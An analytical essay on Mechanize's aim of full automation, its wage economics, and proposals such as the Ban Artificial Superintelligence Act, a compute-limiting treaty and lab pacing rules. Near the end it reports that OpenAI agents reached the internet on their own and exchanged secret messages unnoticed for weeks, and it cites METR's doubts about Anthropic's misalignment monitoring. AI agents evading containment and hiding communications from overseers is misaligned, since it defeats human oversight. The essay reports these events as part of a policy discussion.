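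The hard part of automating software engineering is grading an agent's work. A computer can easily check whether a bug fix passes a set of tests, but it is much harder to grade whether the code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent understood a customer with only a vague idea of what they wanted. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, say that without such grades nobody can know whether an agent could work as an independent engineer or would only save engineers time. They are aiming for a "drop-in remote worker" that can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. They expect software engineering to be among the first office jobs that AI changes but among the last that it fully automates, because engineers can keep moving into planning and management.

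Mechanize is tiny for a company with this goal. It employed five people in 2025, according to Outsource Accelerator. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, and Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists 30 to 50 employees. In 2025, before general models settled famous problems in mathematics, Barnett guessed that full automation would take 10 to 20 years, and his co-founders guessed 20 to 30.

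OpenAI has a similar aim but words it more cautiously. The definition of AGI that Aguirre cites, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is based on ability, so a model could meet it even if every employer kept its staff. Mechanize reaches its goal only when machines are actually doing the work. The definition also covers only "most" economically valuable work, while Mechanize means all of it. This difference matters because people's wages depend heavily on whether any essential work is left for them.

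### Where the economic value lies

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett use the record of American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, to argue against the view that AI can do the most good in science. Many people who favour narrow tools assume this, and Hassabis and other heads of AI companies also expect scientific research to bring many of AI's greatest benefits.

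Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the gain from using the same labour and equipment better. Private research and development (R&D) accounted for only about 0.2 of those 0.8 points in official estimates, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about the same amount to public research. R&D therefore explains roughly 0.4 points out of 1.9, or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods also raised productivity.

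Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 10% more labour would raise American output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D would raise it by a little over 1%. They conclude that if AI can do any kind of work, most of its value lies in doing ordinary work.

The 20% figure probably understates what research contributes. When an invention makes equipment more useful, companies buy more of it, and the statistics count the extra equipment as capital deepening. In the standard growth model, with labour earning 60% of income, each point of total factor productivity eventually produces 1/0.6, or about 1.67, points of labour productivity. The 0.4 points from research would then account for about 0.67 of the 1.9 points, or 35%. That is still a minority, so the correction weakens their argument but doesn't overturn it.

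Output is also a poor measure of medicine's value. If a cheap drug gives someone ten more healthy years, national output includes the price of the drug and whatever the person earns in that time, but not what those years are worth to them. So a campaigner who wants AI to cure cancer can accept every number in Erdil and Barnett's calculation and still prioritise research.

Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would replace many people in more routine jobs before it could do all the work of medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks needed manual skill, equipment or long coordination with other people.

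Events in 2026 have partly contradicted this prediction. General models have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics and taken on a growing share of Anthropic's own research, while large layoffs because of AI remain rare. The prediction has held up better in laboratory science, where people still have to prepare tissue samples.

### AlphaFold and the rest of medicine

Barnett expects AlphaFold to have a much smaller effect on human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many jobs, because discovery is only a small part of medical progress. No amount of spending on medical research in 1925 would have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners need liquid helium and the industry that supplies it did not yet exist. Mechanize's *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* argues that future treatments will likewise need engineering, quality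 control, administration and construction. The founders want AI to do all of this work.

A model by Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, can put rough numbers on this. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a large set of tasks. In the model, the benefit of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do (γ), how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are (θ, a negative number). The further θ is below zero, the less doing one task very well can make up for doing another slowly.

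Suppose AI becomes so good at its share of the tasks that they cost almost nothing, while the research budget stays the same. Jones's formula then implies that progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 / (1 − γ))^(1 + 1/|θ|)

With the strictest possible bottlenecks the exponent is 1, and with θ = −1 it is 2.

| Share of research tasks that AI does at almost no cost | Speed-up with the strictest bottlenecks | Speed-up with θ = −1 |
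|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

A perfect tool for one task in twenty makes research 5 to 11% faster, while AI that does nine tasks in ten makes it at least ten times faster. This supports Barnett's view of AlphaFold taken alone. But the formula gives the same result whether one general system or nine narrow tools do the nine tasks. Campaigners need to know how general agents compare with a large collection of narrow tools, and the formula can't be used to work that out because nobody knows how many of the tasks narrow tools could do.

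Jones also calculates that if machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 10% more capable speeds up progress by only about 2%. More capable AI speeds up progress much less where most of the money goes on people and experiments that AI can't replace.

The MRI example shows that medicine depends on many other industries, but people built those industries and, with better tools, could presumably build the next ones too. Mechanize can fairly claim only that an AI workforce would be faster, at least outside clinical trials, though that speed would be worth a great deal to someone who is ill now.

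Barnett also says that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would make them less useful. Aguirre would agree with much of this, since he traces the usefulness and the danger to the same three properties. They disagree mainly about whether the benefit is worth the risk.

The claim is too strong if it means that every gain in safety reduces usefulness by an equal amount. An agent that prepares payments but needs a person to approve each transfer saves nearly all of the clerical work, and it can't empty the account by itself. The claim is more convincing for the fully automated system that Mechanize wants, because full automation is meant to remove human bottlenecks such as an approval step.

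### Is the path of technology fixed?

The founders' second reply to campaigners is that nobody can choose tools over replacement for long. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) calls the decision between the two "a false choice". It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

Mechanize's founders first cite simultaneous inventions as evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years when they met, yet both had irrigation, currency and cities on a grid. They infer that an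 invention follows quickly once the earlier discoveries it depends on are in place, no matter who makes it.

Mechanize's founders argue that any country that refused AI that does all work would soon fall far behind. They compare such AI to nuclear weapons, which had no substitute and which many countries built or stockpiled. Governments have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, but the founders think these cases are different. Countries could give up nuclear power because they could burn coal or gas instead, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

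Mechanize uses cleaning to explain why tools would lose to full automation in the long run. A better vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner, but each room still needs a person in it. A company with a robot that needs no help can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. Coding tools have already moved some way in this direction, from suggesting lines of code to carrying out whole tasks.

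Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers Mechanize's founders in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that societies don't always use the best technology available to them. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. His better example is renewable energy, which was once too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it for years because of the harm coal did, and it became competitive. He wants the same for AI that assists people.

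Drago also accuses the founders of making a claim that nobody could disprove. If a country gives up a technology, the founders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, and if a ban holds for thirty years, they can say that thirty years is too short. This is a fair criticism of how they treat cloning. Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example than they suggest, since only nine countries have them and many others that could build them have chosen not to.

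Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, rather than disputes about material facts. That seems right here, because the history of technology is long enough for both sides to find supporting examples.

The argument has a more basic weakness. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that stopping one inventor achieves little, but nobody tried to stop both. Training a leading AI model also takes a data centre that a government can find, whereas a smelting experiment fits in one room. And the founders concede that bans can delay a technology, which is all that PauseAI asks for. Even if full automation is inevitable, it matters a great deal whether it comes before or after developers can show that it is safe.

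Drago thinks the founders contradict themselves by recruiting engineers for something they say is inevitable. They can answer that they want it to happen sooner. But if other companies would soon build the same thing, Mechanize can take credit for bringing the cures forward by only a short time. If it brings them forward by several years, governments have that much less time to prepare.

### Wages when machines can do every task

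Suppose a machine can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2, to the same standard. No employer needs to pay a person more than $2 an hour for that work, however well trained the person is. Today the bookkeeper could retrain for a different job, but if machines could do every other kind of work just as cheaply, retraining wouldn't help, and almost no one could earn more than $2 an hour. The exceptions would be people in jobs where customers will pay extra for a human.

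The result is very different if even one essential task still needs a person. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 pays for routine work and $40 for an hour of expert work. If machines take over the routine work for $2, up to $98 is left for the expert. If few people can do the expert task, companies will compete for them and their pay can rise well above $40. If many people can do it, they will compete with one another, and customers will get most of the saving through lower prices. But once a machine can also do the expert task for $2, the expert's pay falls to $2.

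Besiroglu told TechCrunch in April 2025 that wages would rise. According to Dyos, he reasoned that people become "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This describes only the first stage, because there will be no such roles if Mechanize succeeds completely. Six months later, all three founders wrote that full automation would probably make wages collapse.

The economist Pascual Restrepo models the final stage in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, and that its supply keeps growing. In his model, machines eventually do all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may still do some of the rest. A person's pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

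This does not have to mean very low pay. The $2 in the example was an assumption. If computing power is scarce and companies have more profitable uses for it, the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's work might cost $50, and the person could earn $50. Wages would then be enough to live on, even as a tiny share of an enormous economy.

Barnett is gloomier, because he thinks other resources will run short. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts with a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L) and capital (K):

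Y = A × L^a × K^b

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because *a* is less than one, the wage falls when the supply of labour grows and nothing else changes. An AI system that can do any job is in effect an extra worker, and companies may be able to add such workers much faster than they can build factories and railways. The effect on wages depends on what else grows. The table uses *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, except in the last two rows, where *b* is 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 goes to land, whose supply is fixed.

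| What changes | Effect on the wage |
|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | Falls by 60% |
| Ten times the labour and ten times the capital | No change |
| Ten times the labour and three times the technology level | Rises by 19% |
| Ten times the labour and capital, with land fixed | Falls by 21% |
| A thousand times the labour and capital, with land fixed | Falls by half |

Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years, because AI would also speed up technology and construction. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Land and energy would eventually become the limit, and each new AI worker would then push wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages in a similar situation could not stay below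 what people needed to survive, because people starved and the supply of labour shrank. Machines don't need food, so wages could fall below that level, as far as the cost of running the machines.

He guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The model shows how this could happen, but the odds are his own judgement. They depend on how soon AI can also do all physical work and how long innovation outpaces scarcity.

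Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work where machines outperform them by the least. Barnett accepts this but says that it guarantees only a job, not good pay. Suppose an AI system costs $2 an hour and is 100 times as productive as a person at research but only ten times as productive at cooking. The person's comparative advantage is in cooking, but if a person cooks one meal an hour, the system cooks ten for $2, so the person can earn at most 20 cents an hour.

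### Living without wages

The founders don't think low wages would make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) point out that people also receive income from investments, property and the state. They compare the end of work to the end of child labour. When machines made families richer, parents no longer needed their children's wages, and governments set up schools and banned most child labour.

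Mechanize's founders also compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce. Migrants do the rest of the work, and the citizens receive generous pensions. The founders calculate that if full automation multiplied American output by ten and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

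They admit that people who own almost nothing beforehand might "perhaps even starve", but consider this risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Most people are not citizens of one. A garment worker in a poor country, for example, may own no shares and can't vote in the countries where the AI companies pay taxes.

Even in rich countries, a large total gain can leave some people poorer. Suppose full automation makes nine people $20,000 a year richer and one person $50,000 poorer. The group gains $130,000, but the tenth person is worse off unless the others compensate them. Asked whether automating all labour was ethical, Barnett replied that greater wealth "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. Mechanize had no detailed plan for compensating people who lost their jobs.

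The founders expect governments to pay, because they already redistribute a lot of money despite opposition from the rich. Pensioners are good evidence for this view, since they do no paid work and still win a large share of public spending at elections. But pensioners live in countries whose governments and employers need the rest of the population to work. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with the founders that technology largely determines history but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a government doesn't need its citizens' labour, their welfare depends on the kindness of rulers or the power of people who do nothing of economic value, and "neither is a good bet".

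Drago makes a similar argument from the example of countries that depend on oil. Qatar treats its citizens well, but in many other oil states the people in power keep most of the money, because they don't need a productive population to get it. Barnett himself wrote in January 2025 that people might one day lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. The comparison with Qatar also assumes that the AI workers stay under human control. Neither of the founders' October essays explains how people would control trillions of them.

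Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host and investor in Mechanize, is worried about inequality and wrote an essay about it with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Patel (2025) think that full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, and they see no obvious solution. They argue that inequality from the accumulation of capital tended to correct itself in the past, but that advanced AI and robots would probably break that mechanism. Trammell adds in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that much of the new wealth is growing in private companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. The founders' claim that a small amount of capital will be enough for a comfortable life could still be true, but it depends on people owning the right kind.

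Work also has benefits that output statistics leave out. *Preparing for the non-existent future of work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) lists structure, purpose and meaning, which workers enjoy directly, and social ties and political stability, which also benefit other people. People who consider only pay when deciding whether to work may work too little for everyone's good, so a government could have a reason to encourage work even after machines can do it better. But Korinek and Juelfs suspect that in the long run society would do better to provide these benefits in other ways.

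That hope is reasonable for purpose and friendship, which many retired people find without a job, but it is harder to see what would replace the power to strike.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that full automation is close. But in *AI & Jobs*, he says it is worth debating now because leading developers are already planning for it. He wants institutions to adapt faster to keep up with automation. Like the dockworkers, people would have to bargain for their share while employers still need them.

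### The economists' case for steering

Several well-known labour economists reject the idea that companies will automate the right amount of work if governments leave them alone. They want to change which kind of AI is profitable for companies to build, rather than stop AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who later led the study of young workers in payroll records, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that when AI imitates people, they become replaceable and lose bargaining power to whoever owns the AI. If AI instead lets people do new things, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains. The trap is that workers who lose their economic power also lose the political power to change the result. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to favour AI that imitates people.

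He also doubts that automation is the main source of wealth. If an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the later improvement in living standards came from new inventions. The founders of Mechanize would answer that their AI workers could invent things too. Brynjolfsson's example is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but a weaker one against a system that can learn any job.

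Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that companies often automate too much, even if efficiency is all that matters. Some machines, such as many self-checkout tills, are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, so they displace workers without making the economy much more productive. The American tax system encourages this. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that it taxed labour at 25% or more, but equipment and software at only about 5%.

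A tax gap of that size can reverse a company's choice between a person and a machine. If a task costs $100 before tax when a person does it and $110 when a machine does, the person is the cheaper choice for society. After tax, the person costs the company $125 and the machine about $116, so the company buys the machine, which even someone with no objection to automation could consider a mistake.

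Acemoglu has since worked with David Autor and Simon Johnson on what they call pro-worker AI, which makes people's skills and expertise more valuable. They are most hopeful about technology that creates new tasks for people. For example, a system that helps electricians diagnose unfamiliar equipment could let them take on work that used to need a specialist. Besides fairer taxes, they have proposed more public money for research on such tools and more say for workers in how employers use them.

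Drago's proposals go further in the same direction. He wants AI systems that each work for one person, cheaper models that small businesses can run themselves, and narrow systems good enough to outcompete general ones ("AlphaFold for everything"). He thinks tools for individuals could improve faster than systems for replacing staff, because they would have more customers and quicker feedback. His own company is building tools for individuals, so he has a stake in being right. He wrote when agents were still unreliable, and they have since taken over much of the work of coding.

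The main objection to steering is that nobody can make a good choice of direction in advance. AlphaFold2 automated the work of some prediction specialists and gave crystallographers a better starting point, and economists needed years of data to see which effect was larger. GitHub Copilot looked like a tool that assisted programmers, but it was also an early step towards agents that write whole programs. An official deciding in 2021 which of the two to subsidise for helping workers could easily have chosen wrongly.

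The direction can also depend on how people choose to use a system, as when the Swedish trial kept a radiologist for every mammogram. Steering is therefore more practical when an employer is about to use a system than when an engineer is inventing it, which is a reason to give workers a say. Equal taxes don't require a forecast either, because they remove a reason to automate badly and leave companies to find out which automation is worthwhile.

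But steering by price becomes weaker as AI gets cheaper. The tax gap in the example changes a company's decision only if the machine costs at most about 19% more than the person before tax (1.25/1.05 ≈ 1.19). If a machine can do for $2 what a person does for $30, the company will buy the machine under any plausible tax. The economists' proposals suit mediocre automation, which is common now. They would do little to stop the drop-in worker that Mechanize wants to make possible, and preventing that would require legal limits on the systems themselves.

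## Proposals to permit tools and restrict general replacement

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, members of Congress and the heads of leading AI companies proposed limits on the most advanced AI systems. AlphaFold would almost certainly stay legal under every proposal. The proposals differ in how they would treat the coding agents that companies already use, and none would forbid a system for replacing workers.

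### The Statement on Superintelligence

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories want to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who would use fairer taxes to steer AI.

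The sentence they signed doesn't mention tools, but several signatories praise them in their comments. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban "in the usual sense".

The two conditions are close to the safety assurance and consent in the campaigners' third premise. The Statement leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree and how much public support is enough. That is reasonable for a petition meant to attract people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, but a law would have to settle both questions.

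### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also proposes a ban.

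Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence after releasing a summary of their bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The bill covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

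Dropping the word "match" matters to workers, because a system that only equals an employee can still replace that employee. It also matters which humans a court would use for the comparison. Suppose an agent does every office task better than 60% of office workers and worse than the other 40%. It beats human performance if the standard is a typical worker, but not if it is the best worker. The agent is clearly not superintelligent under the Statement's definition, which refers to all humans.

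The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations), regardless of their abilities. Once the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

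The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Roll Call and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describe five of them:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
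- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in an earlier period, mostly because AI helps with the research. It is debatable whether this speedup counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automating research is enough to break the rule.

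This reading of the text is convincing. The sponsors could reply that they mean to ban such systems, since they think companies are already losing control of them. According to their summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it. But an agent that can write and debug a payroll program can do much the same for a program that trains AI, and removing its ability to work on AI training would probably damage its ability to do ordinary programming.

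Reason also objects that the bill targets systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak because drug regulators also require evidence before anyone has been hurt. The magazine makes a stronger objection to the criminal penalties, which apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Roughly, being reckless means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who suspected that a model might learn to deceive people, and trained it anyway, could therefore face prison. That threat would make engineers careful if the bill's list of traits were precise, but because deception is so common in language models, it could make them avoid general-purpose models altogether.

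In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Congress could write such a law to restrict how people use AI rather than what it can do. A bank could then keep its coding agent, but a laboratory could not use the same agent to build the next one. The law would address a danger that worries many safety researchers, but it would not protect the bank's programmers from being replaced.

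Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs", but the sponsors' summary contains no exemption for narrow systems. AlphaFold2 is far too small to fall under the pause, and four of the five reported traits don't fit it. The fifth, about weapons, is less clear. A prosecutor could argue that AlphaFold's confidence scores, which help researchers choose among designed proteins, would also help someone design a toxin. That argument would be weak for AlphaFold2 but stronger for a program that designs proteins itself, however narrow.

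### A treaty that limits computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns the Statement's demand into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, whose views on AGI Karnofsky criticised in 2012. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published their proposal.

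Under one proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. AlphaFold2 is below the lower threshold. Its training took about eleven days on 128 cores, and Google rates each core at roughly 60 trillion operations a second, so the total was at most about 7 × 10^21. A successor that used a hundred times as many operations could still be legal, with approval and monitoring.

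Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for training a leading model.

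The treaty would restrict the training of new models but let people keep using current ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the treaty, nobody could train another model on that scale, but a company that already had DeepSeek-R1 could keep running it.

A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run just under the limit would produce a model as good as one that now takes nine times the computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms. They want to restrict as little research as possible, but this is the part of the treaty most likely to affect tools like AlphaFold, which depends on attention layers that came from language processing. If researchers could not work on the next general method of that kind,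 narrow systems would have to do without it too.

Scher and colleagues wanted to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, and they warned that further advances could make the treaty less effective. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development by August 2026. A treaty that left such models in use would start later than Scher and colleagues intended.

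### Proposals from the laboratories

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes a general pause. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require leading laboratories to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The government could block risky training. Laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

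The wait would slow the laboratories only moderately. If a laboratory took 180 days to get from one much stronger model to the next, and did nothing while it waited, each step would take 240 to 270 days. In practice its staff would keep working with an older model, so the delay would be shorter. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An extra 60 days would not give such institutions much time.

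OpenAI's leaders propose a limit on ability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The measure they have in mind is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

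perplexity = (1/p1 × 1/p2 × … × 1/pN)^(1/N)

For example, a model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between four equally likely words. Better predictions give a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning (graded practice).

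That last objection matters most for workers. Training a model to do a task doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting text. If a company trained a model in simulated workplaces, like those that Mechanize sells, the model could learn to do an accountant's job while its perplexity stayed the same or even got worse. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage the kind of training that Mechanize thinks will replace workers.

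### AlphaFold, a coding agent and an office agent

The table applies the five proposals to three systems. One of them, a hypothetical office agent, can do most office jobs about as well as a competent employee, but no better.

| Proposal | AlphaFold2 | A current coding agent | An agent for most office jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Allowed, unless a court applied the weapons trait | Banned if it has any listed trait, as the sponsors imply | Probably banned for its traits |
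| Scher and colleagues | Allowed without approval | Existing agents allowed; no new training above 10^24 operations | Banned if it needs a large new training run |
| Amodei | Probably not covered | Allowed after risk assessment and testing | Allowed after risk assessment and testing |
| OpenAI | Not covered, because it doesn't predict text | Allowed if within the agreed limit | Allowed if within the agreed limit |

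The proposals differ most over coding agents. Under the bill, merely possessing one could be a crime. Scher and colleagues fear superintelligence at least as much as the bill's sponsors do, but they would let people keep using existing agents because they think the danger lies in further progress.

None of the proposals uses potential job losses as a reason to forbid the office agent while allowing the coding agent. Inspectors could not easily tell the two agents apart by examining the model, since both might run on the same model with different software attached. A law that treated them differently would probably have to regulate what employers do with a model, much as the dockworkers' contract regulates cranes.

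### Replacing workers doesn't take superintelligence

An employer can replace an accountant with an agent that does the accounts well enough and costs less, even if the agent doesn't outperform every accountant. A ban on superintelligence could therefore succeed completely while companies replaced most of their office staff.

The campaigners worry about AI replacing workers. In Hardin's announcement, Aguirre objects to AI "designed to replace people", and economic displacement comes first in a list of the dangers. But the Statement asks for a ban only on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also help to prevent mass unemployment. It would help by stopping new training runs, but companies could still replace staff by building better software around the models they already had.

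The bill would probably stop the office agent, though not because it replaces workers. An agent that can do most office jobs can presumably write software, and may be able to help with AI research or deceive a customer. If a company managed to remove all the listed traits and got a charter, it could sell the agent to every employer in the country.

Someone who mainly fears extinction could reasonably be satisfied with one of these proposals, but someone who mainly fears that people will lose their jobs and bargaining power would need a law that measured how much of people's work a system can do. Such a law would be hard to write because different measures produce very different results. A company facing a legal limit would report the share of projects its AI leads, while a union would probably quote the share of code the AI writes, which is far higher at Anthropic.

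### Whether the public has agreed

The Future of Life Institute published an American opinion poll with the Statement. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the exact wording of the questions.

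Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence seems to count everyone except the 5% who supported the current situation. The 95% would include people with no opinion and people who want superintelligence under light regulation. The 64% is a better measure of support for the Statement's ban. It is a clear majority, but about a third of the public did not share that view.

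The wording could matter a great deal, because it is easy to agree that a dangerous technology should wait until it is safe. A question that also mentioned delayed cures, or the possibility that China would develop the technology first, might well get less support. The institute also campaigns for the ban, so a poll by a neutral organisation would be more persuasive. None of the three figures measures opinion of AI that only matches people at work, so the poll doesn't establish whether they would accept general labour replacement.

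Even a better poll would fall short of consent. Using a chatbot isn't consent to being replaced either, though AI companies could say it is. A customer who uses one to plan a holiday hasn't agreed to an employer using the same model to do the customer's job. A law would come closer to consent, since voters can remove the legislators who passed it, but American voters can't consent for garment workers and call-centre staff in other countries.

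Restrictions also need agreement from the people they affect. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring nearly every other country into their treaty, including some reluctant ones, and they mention sanctions for those that refuse to join. A patient in a country that joined under pressure would have little say in giving up any treatments that better AI might have found.

### Whether developers have shown that their systems are safe

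The best outside evidence on safety comes from METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

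A system that is safe because it isn't very capable becomes less safe as it improves. About two weeks after this review, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the review's reassurance may not last long. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, researchers set a limit in advance on how many more cancers the new method could miss, and they would have seen a failure in the data. METR doubts that Anthropic would notice the equivalent failure.

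The bill's sponsors point to failures that have already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The account comes from politicians who want a ban, and the incident caused nothing close to a catastrophe, but it is still good evidence that a leading laboratory can lose track of its agents for days.

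The same announcement quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their systems outgrew their safeguards. By making them, the companies accept that safety should come first, but each decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. METR's review suggests that this self-assessment is not enough. The third premise requires developers to show that their models are safe, and Anthropic has not done that, although the review does not show that the models are dangerous.

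### The case against restriction

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, ending the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They think the risk of extinction justifies these drawbacks, and note that many experts put that risk at around 10%.

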